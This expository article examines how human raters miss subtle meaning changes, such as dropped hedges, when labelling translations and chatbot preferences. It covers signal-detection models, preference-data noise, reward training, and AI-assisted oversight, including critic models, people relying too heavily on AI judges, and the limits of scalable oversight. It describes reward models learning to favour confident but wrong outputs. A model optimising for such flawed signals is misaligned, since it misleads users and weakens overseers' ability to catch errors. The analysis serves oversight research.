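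### Why choosing should be easier

Signal detection theory, in which d′ measures how much more suspicious altered texts seem on average than faithful ones, predicts how much a comparison should help. Suppose a rater judges single texts, half of them altered, and leans neither towards reporting nor towards silence. The criterion then lies halfway between the two averages, and the share of correct judgements is

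one text: Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

Φ is the reverse of z, so it converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below that position. A rater who sees an altered and a faithful text together can simply reject the more suspicious one. The difference in suspicion averages d′, but it contains the noise from both texts, which raises its standard deviation from 1 to √2. The share of correct choices is therefore

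two texts: Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

With a d′ of 1, a rater would be right 69 per cent of the time when judging one text and 76 per cent when choosing between two.

Choosing between two texts also forces cautious raters to act on weak suspicions. Rater B in the invented test at the start caught 40 per cent of the altered segments and passed 98 per cent of the faithful ones, so 69 per cent of B's verdicts were right. With the same d′ of 1.8, B would choose correctly between two texts about 90 per cent of the time. Rater C, who could barely tell altered segments from faithful ones, would improve only from 58 to 62 per cent. Nartker and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with unexpected objects on a screen. Of the people who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 58.5 per cent still answered correctly when they had to say whether the object was red or blue.

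Real comparisons often fall short of the predicted √2 gain. Landy derives the gain in *Signal Detection Theory* by assuming that the noise in the two items is independent and that people detect a signal equally well in either position, but notes that typical data do not fit. For *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 experiments in which people chose between two successive stimuli, and ran one of their own. They found little evidence that such choices are unbiased, and their own results contradicted the √2 prediction. Raters may also have less time per text, because someone with three minutes for a pair has half as long for each text as someone with three minutes for one.

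The gain disappears under the threshold models Landy describes, in which an observer either detects something or doesn't, with no degrees of suspicion in between. Suppose a rater notices 40 per cent of changes and never raises a false alarm. When judging single texts, half of them altered, this rater correctly judges 40 per cent of the altered texts and all of the faithful ones, or 70 per cent overall. When choosing between an altered text and a faithful one, the rater notices the change in 40 per cent of pairs and guesses correctly in half of the rest, which is again 70 per cent. A reader who never registered the word "may" probably has no faint suspicion that it is missing, so this model may suit lost hedges better than the graded one.

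Comparison can also help more than the formula predicts. If two outputs share most of their wording, an odd phrase in one is usually in the other too, so it doesn't affect which one the rater chooses. If the noise in the rater's impressions of the two outputs has a correlation of 0.5, the share of correct choices at d′ = 1 rises to 84 per cent. Two translations of one sentence may well be this similar, but two chatbot answers to the same question often have little wording in common.

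### Marking two translations at once

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested comparison with professional translators who regularly mark errors using MQM. The same three translators evaluated each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and ranking two on a five-point scale without marking errors. The texts were 377 Chinese–English and 104 English–German news segments from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Song and colleagues paired systems of similar quality because small differences are the hardest to judge. They left out the segments evaluated by one Chinese–English translator who had marked far more errors than the others.

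| | One at a time | Side by side | Ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked consistently, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | |
| Shared errors marked consistently, English–German | 45% | 79% | |
| Pairs judged equal, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
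| Pairs judged equal, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement improved but remained low in every format. Consistency improved much more. When two translations contained the same error, translators working on one at a time often marked it in only one, which wrongly made that translation look worse.

Consistency also rose for translations the translators had not seen side by side, from 27 to 47 per cent in Chinese–English and from 46 to 64 per cent in English–German. Song and colleagues think that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general. However, the one-at-a-time marks date from 2023 and the others from 2024, so an extra year of practice could explain this part of the improvement. The further gain for translations shown together, about 21 and 15 percentage points, is a safer estimate of the effect of comparison itself.

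These figures do not measure whether translators notice errors, since a translator who misses an error in both translations is still consistent. There is some direct evidence that translators noticed more when they worked side by side, because in Chinese–English they marked more major accuracy errors that way. They had already marked some of these as terminology or style errors when rating one translation at a time. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many errors that had not been marked at all the first time. There was no such increase in English–German, and Zouhar and colleagues' raters marked fewer errors when they saw three translations together. Comparing translations probably helps raters notice some errors they would otherwise miss, mainly those that appear in only one of the translations.

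Song and colleagues interpret the additional ties as a sign that translators better recognised equal quality. This is convincing for side-by-side marking, where a tie means that the translator's marks add up to the same penalty for both translations. A tie in the ranking could equally mean that the translator overlooked a difference. For one pair of English–German systems, the same system was significantly ahead under both kinds of marking, but the other was slightly ahead in the ranking, where 37 per cent of the individual judgements were ties. Ranking costs about a third less than ordinary MQM, but the two procedures agreed on the better translation, or on a tie, in only 54 to 57 per cent of cases, although the same people did both. Most preference data come from ranking.

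### What a missed change does to the label

A simple model shows how missed changes affect preference labels. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular dataset. One output is faithful and the other contains a subtle meaning change. A rater notices the change with probability d (not the same as d′) and then chooses the faithful output. A rater who doesn't notice chooses on other grounds, and prefers the changed output with probability q. The faithful output then wins with probability

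P = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

If raters who miss the change are equally likely to choose either output, q is 0.5. With d = 0.4, the faithful output then wins 70 per cent of the time, so the labels are noisy but mostly correct.

However, raters may prefer the changed output for other reasons. Removing a hedge makes a sentence shorter and more assertive, and more assertive outputs received higher quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, so q could be above 0.5. With q = 0.7 and d = 0.4, the faithful output wins 58 per cent of the time. If d falls to 0.2, it wins only 44 per cent of the time, so raters choose the output with the error in most comparisons, even though every rater who saw the error rejected it.

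The point at which the labels turn around follows from the formula. The changed output wins with probability q(1 − d), so the two outputs are level when q(1 − d) = ½, which gives

d = 1 − 1 ÷ (2q)

At q = 0.6, at least 17 per cent of raters must notice the change for most labels to be correct. This threshold rises to 29 per cent at q = 0.7 and 44 per cent at q = 0.9, and it never exceeds 50 per cent. The estimated hit rates for trained annotators are mostly above the threshold, but they cover all kinds of error, and the rates for subtle changes are probably lower.

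Collecting more labels per pair helps only if raters choose the faithful output more than half the time. If five raters judge each pair independently and the majority decides, a win rate of 58 per cent for the faithful output rises to 65 per cent, but a win rate of 44 per cent falls to 39 per cent. With 101 raters, the figures would be about 95 and 11 per cent. In the second case, voting removes random error but also discards most of the correct labels, because they are usually in the minority.

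An average hit rate can hide this problem. Suppose half of the changes are fairly easy to notice (d = 0.7) and half are hard (d = 0.1), so the average is still 0.4. With q = 0.7, a single rater chooses the faithful output 58 per cent of the time overall, as before. A majority of five raises this only to 60 per cent, because it is right on 93 per cent of the easy pairs but only 27 per cent of the hard ones.

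### Planted errors in paired answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured something close to P. They had GPT-4 write several answers to each of 40 general questions, including a correct answer, answers with planted factual errors and answers with language mistakes, and edited them by hand where necessary. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones included false facts and bad advice. In 5,280 comparisons, 377 crowd workers chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons.

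Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A gap between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)), with a tie counting as half a win. For answers of about 100 words, the ratings imply that the correct version would beat the flawed one this often:

| Flaw in the other answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
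| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Grammatical errors | 61% | 58% |

The crowd penalised bad grammar about as much as several serious falsehoods. The experts were much better at rejecting answers with several errors, but a single minor error made almost no difference to either group's choices. If raters who noticed nothing chose at random, a win rate of 52 per cent would mean that about one crowd worker in 20 noticed the minor error and held it against the answer. Others may have noticed an invented name and thought it unimportant.

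The expert figures are rough, because some versions of the answers appeared in only about 28 of the 200 comparisons. They may also be too close to 50 per cent, since Elo ratings start equal and need many comparisons to move apart.

### From labels to rewards

A reward model has to turn choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply in *Diverging Preferences*. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

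P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Elo uses the same formula on another scale, where 100 points equal a reward gap of about 0.58. Solving for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

The examples from the noticing model translate into these gaps in favour of the faithful output:

| d | q | Win rate, one rater | Reward gap | Win rate, majority of five | Reward gap |
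|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 58% | 0.32 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 44% | −0.24 | 39% | −0.45 |

In the last row, the reward model would learn to score the changed output higher, and majority voting would nearly double the error. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of a single winner. Using these shares would avoid the near-doubling, but the gap would still be negative.

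Real reward models learn features that predict the winner across thousands of pairs, rather than a separate score gap for each pair, and a lost hedge is only one of many such features. If confident sentences win more often than cautious ones, the model can learn to reward confidence in general, whether or not the confidence is justified. Pairs in which raters caught an overstatement weaken this tendency.

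A small gap can have a large effect once another model trains on it. Training usually aims to maximise reward while keeping the model close to the original, and a setting called β controls how strongly it penalises departures. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of producing one output instead of another by e^(gap ÷ β). Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) set β to 0.5 in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. At that value, if the original model produced the faithful and changed sentences equally often, a gap of 0.32 would shift the faithful-to-changed ratio to 66:34, and a gap of −0.24 would shift it to 38:62. Actual training only approximates this optimum, and a lower β would make both shifts larger.

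### Agreement in preference datasets

Raters often disagree when choosing between chat answers. Zhang and colleagues examined two preference datasets. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and on 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. These counts leave out pairs where annotators had at most slight preferences. Agreement, measured by a kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

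Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divergent pairs to work out why annotators had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, and that developers should not treat it as noise. The evidence supports this, but it shows little about how often raters miss errors. The sample contains only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If all four overlook a changed number, they may well agree, and the pair would then be left out. The researchers who classified the causes of disagreement could also have missed subtle errors and attributed the disagreement to length or format.

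The same study found that reward models don't reflect disagreement between annotators well. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79 per cent when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66 per cent even when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67 and 58 per cent.

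Reported agreement is far higher for some datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. The annotators included programmers and people with science degrees, and had to justify each choice in writing. But the researchers calculated this figure after filtering the data. They kept the three labels that agreed most out of the three to five for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the series, reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.47 to 0.71 and then 0.79 as the researchers improved and filtered the annotations.

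Filtering removes careless labels, but it can also remove the label of the one rater who was right. If each of five raters has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a subtle change, at least one will notice it in 67 per cent of cases, but at least three will in only 6 per cent. A procedure that keeps the most similar labels will therefore often discard the only sign of an error and make agreement look better. A reviewer could instead check the dissenting rater's written reasons, since a claim such as "the article says 'may'" takes seconds to confirm.

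Raters also do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of them. The rate was 74 per cent where they had originally found one response much better, and 59 per cent where they had found it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This is sensible for measuring models, but it excludes the pairs whose differences raters considered small, which may include pairs where they overlooked a change in meaning.

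Estimates of how many labels are wrong, and not just disputed, depend on what the labels are compared with. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 19 to 37 per cent of crowd workers' preferences contradicted those of experts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 per cent of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. It also argues that complex or ambiguous requests produce more noise. Subtle meaning changes would make the noise more uneven.

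### Training on wrong labels

Since nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, Gao and colleagues created wrong ones on purpose. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth and corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of the resulting preferences. They used these preferences to train a smaller language model to summarise Reddit posts or answer users' requests, then measured how often its outputs beat those it produced before this training.

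Up to a noise rate of 30 per cent, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still did more good than harm at 45 per cent noise, but not at 50 per cent. It made no significant difference whether the errors were completely random, concentrated on close pairs, or due to an imprecise reward model.

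*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline in reward models. With a quarter of the training labels replaced by random ones, the model picked the better answer in 80 per cent of cases on RewardBench, a standard test. With three quarters replaced, it did so in 72 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary chat answers fell only from 93 to 87 per cent, but accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult chat comparisons fell from 68 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues warn that RewardBench contains accidental clues to the right answer, such as the format of mathematical solutions, so the absolute figures may overstate the models' accuracy.

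These experiments don't show that shared misses are harmless below a noise rate of 30 per cent, because none of the types of noise Gao and colleagues tested made raters systematically prefer one kind of error. A dataset can have a moderate noise rate overall even if most of its labels for a particular kind of change are wrong. For example, suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 pairs are ordinary and have 15 per cent wrong labels, while the other 1,000 contain a lost hedge. If those 1,000 follow the noticing model with d = 0.2 and q = 0.7, 56 per cent of their labels are wrong. The overall noise rate is then 19 per cent, which looks tolerable given Gao and colleagues' results, but most of the labels for lost hedges favour the error.

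Methods that correct for noise can make this worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version, which assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

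On average, this has the same effect as replacing an observed win rate P with (P − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε). With ε at 20 per cent, a win rate of 70 per cent for the faithful output rises to 83 per cent, as intended. But a win rate of 44 per cent falls to 40 per cent, because the method strengthens the majority preference even when the majority is wrong.

Gao and colleagues tried two other remedies. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, mostly failed to help and sometimes did harm. Keeping only the pairs with confident labels helped with some types of noise. However, this filter doesn't remove errors that raters share, because when they all prefer the more assertive summary, they produce a confident label for the wrong output.

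### Collecting better labels

More labels and better statistics cannot recover a change that most raters overlooked, so the remedies have to start with the rater's task. The simplest is to let raters say they see no difference. In the example with d = 0.2 and q = 0.7, if half the raters who notice nothing declare a tie, the faithful output's share of the remaining labels rises from 44 to 53 per cent. Raters who prefer the confident version have no reason to declare a tie, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

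Preference datasets handle ties differently. Pugachev and colleagues' dataset offers "both good" and "both bad" options, which separate two cases that a single tie option would combine. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26 per cent of the labels in MultiPref are ties, and ignores them in training. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tell raters to use ties "very, very rarely". This instruction yields more usable labels, but it pushes raters who have noticed no change in meaning to choose on style.

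Raters can also answer a separate question about accuracy. Pugachev and colleagues' annotators compared each pair on ten types of error before giving an overall preference, so a developer can train on the factuality labels even when raters based their overall preference on style. However, raters may not check the facts even when asked about accuracy. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, the correct answer's expected win rate against an answer with one minor error rose from 54 to 63 per cent among experts, but only from 52 to 54 per cent among crowd workers.

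Annotators' written reasons for their preferences have a similar limit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9 per cent of the justifications it analysed mention stylistic factors, and takes this as a sign that annotators followed the instruction to focus on substance. But annotators who trusted an answer because it sounded authoritative might sincerely call it more accurate.

Marking passages before choosing, as in MQM, should make raters read more closely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters highlight what they like and dislike in both responses and give reasons before stating a preference. However, the instructions ask them to "briefly skim" the source material. A rater who does that might mark clumsy or irrelevant passages well but miss that a response dropped the word "may" from a claim in the source.

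Experts are worth paying for mainly where the crowd falls below the threshold. With q = 0.7, one expert who notices half of the changes chooses the faithful output 65 per cent of the time, and no number of crowd workers with d = 0.2 can match that by voting. A developer with a limited budget could send experts only the pairs in which the outputs differ in a number, a name, a negation or a hedge. The experts would still need time to check the source, since a single minor error had little effect on Wu and Aji's experts.

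A rating tool can also point out the differences. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses a language model to break each answer into short claims, links similar claims across the two answers and prints less relevant ones in lighter grey. In an experiment, 160 people each compared five pairs of answers with this tool and five with an ordinary display. Their choices matched the HH-RLHF labels 66.3 per cent of the time with the tool and 61.6 per cent without it, but they took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with the tool. The gain in agreement rose to 6.4 percentage points when the analysis left out participants who had rated themselves completely certain.

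The gain is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the HH-RLHF labels used as ground truth contain many errors. Participants were also judging which answer was more helpful, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. The linked claims are the more promising feature for detecting subtle meaning changes, since they would put "may reduce" directly opposite "reduces". The grey print could make raters miss an age limit or a side effect that is treated as less relevant. If the model that extracts the claims drops the "may", both columns will show the same claim, and a rater who relies on them will not see the difference.

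## Human oversight with help from AI

People who oversee an AI system read some of its outputs and decide which to accept, or which of two to reward. This works only if they can tell a good output from a bad one, which gets harder to do unaided as outputs grow longer and more complex. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, which would make it very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Researchers call the problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight". One common proposal is to give the supervisor an AI assistant.

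The usual argument for an assistant is that checking a critique is easier than producing one. A reader might have to go through the whole article to find the lost hedge in the drug summary. If an assistant points out that "may reduce" in the article became "reduces" in the summary, the reader can confirm the error in seconds. But when the assistant reports nothing, the reader has to either trust it or search the article anyway.

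### Suggested error marks

In translation, an AI assistant can mark likely errors before the human rater starts. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tests this with the ESA procedure. A program based on GPT-4 made the first set of marks. Professional translators then deleted, changed or added marks and chose the score themselves. The researchers preferred a program that marked too many errors to one that marked too few, because deleting a wrong mark takes less time than searching a translation for a missed error.

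They used the same English–German translations and the same attention check with random words as Kocmi and colleagues, and made sure the program's marks did not cover the random words.

| | Unaided | With suggested marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Random words marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored lower | 86% | 76% |
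| Agreement between translators' scores (rank correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The program alone made 1.51 marks per segment, so most of the increase comes from suggestions that the translators accepted. Zouhar and colleagues did not have the extra marks checked one by one, but indirect signs suggest that most are correct. With suggestions, the translators' scores for individual segments came closer to those from WMT's earlier, high-quality MQM campaign.

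A rough calculation supports this. Published figures imply that Zouhar and colleagues' translators deleted about a fifth of the suggested marks. When Riley and colleagues had translators revise English–German marks, they deleted 71 per cent of planted false marks and 10 per cent of their own earlier marks. If Zouhar and colleagues' translators behaved similarly, about one suggestion in six was false, and false marks made up about 6 per cent of the suggestions they accepted. However, the planted marks were on randomly chosen words, and a program's real mistakes are more believable. If the translators deleted only half of the program's false marks, 16 per cent of the accepted suggestions would be false.

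Translators marked the random words more often with help than without, which is evidence that suggested marks did not draw attention away from errors the program missed. They also made as many changes to the program's marks at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they did not start approving everything. Encountering an error the program had missed made them warier. They accepted 84 per cent of its suggestions in the document before an attention check and 73 per cent in the one after it.

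But the inserted words were nonsense, which attracts attention whether or not the program marks it. A better test would leave a plausible error unmarked, such as a changed date.

The program found no errors in 24 per cent of segments, and translators added none in 88 per cent of those. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that evaluators could skip such segments, which would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. This is sensible for rankings but riskier for oversight, because no person would see the errors that the program cannot detect. The 88 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because unaided translators made 0.45 marks per segment on average and so must have left at least 55 per cent of all segments unmarked.

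An assistant can also share the blind spots of the system it checks. If a model mistranslates a sentence because it misunderstood the source, it could easily misunderstand it again when checking the translation. GPT-4 was one of the translation systems in the evaluation, and both the assistant and the translators it helped ranked GPT-4 first. GPT-4 may have deserved that ranking, but Zouhar and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias and suggest combining marks from two different models.

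### Written critiques

A written critique explains what is wrong as well as where. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did the same for code in 2024. Their critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

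More recent critics can examine whole scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI research, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, then ran a second pass to remove false alarms. Each report gave the location of the supposed mistake and the reasoning for flagging it. For example, the program reported that a paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs of items when it was about 0.3 million. A person can check that by looking up the dataset, without reading the rest of the paper.

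The researchers checked 316 of these reports from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. They knew that the program had flagged each one, so they may have accepted some too readily. Of the confirmed mistakes, the program had rated 76 as potentially serious and the researchers rated 86 that way, but only 62 were in both groups.

Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers to estimate how much the program missed. It found 60 per cent of them overall and 56 per cent of those in ordinary text. A person who read only its reports would usually be looking at a real mistake, but would miss two in five of the planted ones.

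Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made a harder set, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reviewer would notice. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Litvak used a model to judge whether each comment matched a planted error, and spot-checked its judgments.

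All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak removed a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system produced a question about whether the researchers had left any out. Litvak also cites *AbsenceBench* (2025), which found that models are bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions of a document. If that is still true of newer models, an assistant would be least useful for checking whether a summary has left out a side effect.

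Litvak did not measure false positives, which determine how useful such a reviewer is to a person. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but somebody would have to read them all to find out. The 11 configurations with published counts made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Catching 93 errors instead of 71 could therefore mean reading about seven times as many comments. A tired reader might miss a correct comment among so many, just as raters miss a changed word.

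Litvak ran these systems between March and June 2026, and newer models may catch more. Readers will still need to know how many of the comments are wrong.

### Relying on the assistant

Whether help improves oversight depends on what people do with the assistant's reports and on how carefully they read everything else. A simple model separates the two. Suppose the assistant flags a share a of the real errors, the person accepts a share r of those flags, and the person finds a share h of the errors that the assistant missed. The share found in total is then

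H = a × r + (1 − a) × h

Suppose a person finds 40 per cent of errors alone, and then works with an assistant that flags 60 per cent of them. If the person accepts nine in ten correct flags and reads the rest as carefully as before, they will find 70 per cent. If they relax and find only 10 per cent of the unflagged errors, they will find 58 per cent in total, which is still better than working alone.

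An assistant can raise the average detection rate while causing people to miss more subtle errors. Suppose a person could find 40 per cent of subtle errors unaided, and the assistant flags only 20 per cent of them. A person who relaxes because they have the assistant will now find 26 per cent. A developer who tested the assistant mainly on obvious errors would not notice this decline.

How much people rely on an AI assistant depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI outputs. An assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The researchers also used the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's, which was more accurate than using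 either alone. This method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, but a smoothly worded meaning change could leave both the AI and a human reader confident in a wrong rating.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people rely too much on automation and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. One study it cites, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), found that over-reliance falls when people are made to think first, for example by deciding before they see the AI's advice.

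Dong and colleagues used such a procedure with an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and rated each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They had told the participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that any errors were planted.

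The experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors. An error counted as caught if an expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 per cent for two-point errors to 41 per cent for three-point errors and 55 per cent for four-point errors. The experts rejected 10 per cent of the judge's correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so they could partly distinguish good scores from bad ones but leaned towards accepting scores. They caught undeserved praise more often (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent).

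The planted errors were wrong scores rather than changed words, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an assisted reader would notice a missing "may". Some of the misses may also be differences of opinion. The experts' ratings had an alpha of only 0.38 before they saw the judge's scores, and an expert who had already given a 2 would agree with a planted 2. The researchers limited this problem by excluding planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus.

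Experts rarely changed their ratings, whether the judge's score was correct (17 per cent of cases) or deliberately wrong (21 per cent). Keeping a sound rating is the right response to a wrong score. Of the changes experts made after seeing a deliberately wrong score, 17 per cent moved towards it, or about 11 of the 312 ratings. Giving their own rating before seeing the judge's score may have protected experts from being misled, but all of them did this, so there is no comparison group.

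The benefit is also uncertain. On scores that the researchers had not changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's comments. But the researcher who set the reference ratings had also read those comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' unaided ratings. The study had no group that rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may come from rating the videos a second time.

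The judge did find at least one error that all 12 experts had missed. A video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, and the experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The judge helped here by supplying that knowledge, and more careful reading would not have caught this kind of error.

### When there is no answer to look up

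Some oversight decisions are about quality rather than faithfulness, and people can't settle them by checking a source or running a test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do. Models that could do this might substitute for researchers' feedback or help people choose between proposals.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had strong confidence and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. Scores from researchers outside the discussion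 pair agreed with it 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the other models did no better than chance.

The 77 per cent figure is for people judging pairs chosen for being clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53 per cent of preferences, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, since researchers afterwards agreed with those outside their discussion pair only 49 per cent of the time. Agreement rose only for preferences held with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. The discussions may have helped researchers learn which of their judgements deserved confidence, although each of these figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

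According to the recorded discussions, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal in 17 per cent of disagreements, and both found its text confusing in another 6 per cent. More often, they disagreed about how well a technique would work (23 per cent) or how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21 per cent). An AI assistant could correct a misreading by quoting the relevant passage, but quoting could not settle the other disagreements.

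The schedule was also tight, with about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both figures.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall average implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but a person who relied on the model for same-question pairs would usually pick the proposal that the researchers liked less.

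Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to rank the models. But the results suggest that general ability alone is not enough for a model to agree with researchers on this kind of judgement.

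The wording of the prompt can also change what an AI judge reports. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals, using expert judgements as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, caught 5.4 per cent of the unsound proposals and passed all the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6 per cent of the sound ones.

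The harsher prompt probably made the model reject more proposals without making it better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Its d′ with that prompt was about 0.8. A judge with the same d′ that caught only 5.4 per cent of unsound proposals would reject fewer than 1 per cent of sound ones, which is consistent with the model's results under the ordinary prompt. Someone who saw only the model's approvals under the ordinary prompt would get a very different impression of the proposals from someone who saw only its objections under the harsher one.

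### Is checking easier than producing?

For some tasks, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it. A computer can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate safety research tasks even to AIs they do not trust, if the result is a number that is easy to verify. One example is making a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and frmsaul doubts that every question can take this form. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is one of the harder cases.

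Checking a text against its source combines two tasks. The first is confirming a reported error, which usually requires reading only one sentence and the matching source passage. The second is confirming that the text contains no errors. For a summary, this takes almost as much reading as writing one, because the checker has to know the article well enough to notice what is missing or overstated. The argument that checking is easier than writing holds for the first task, but an AI assistant makes the second easier only to the extent that people can trust it not to have missed any errors.

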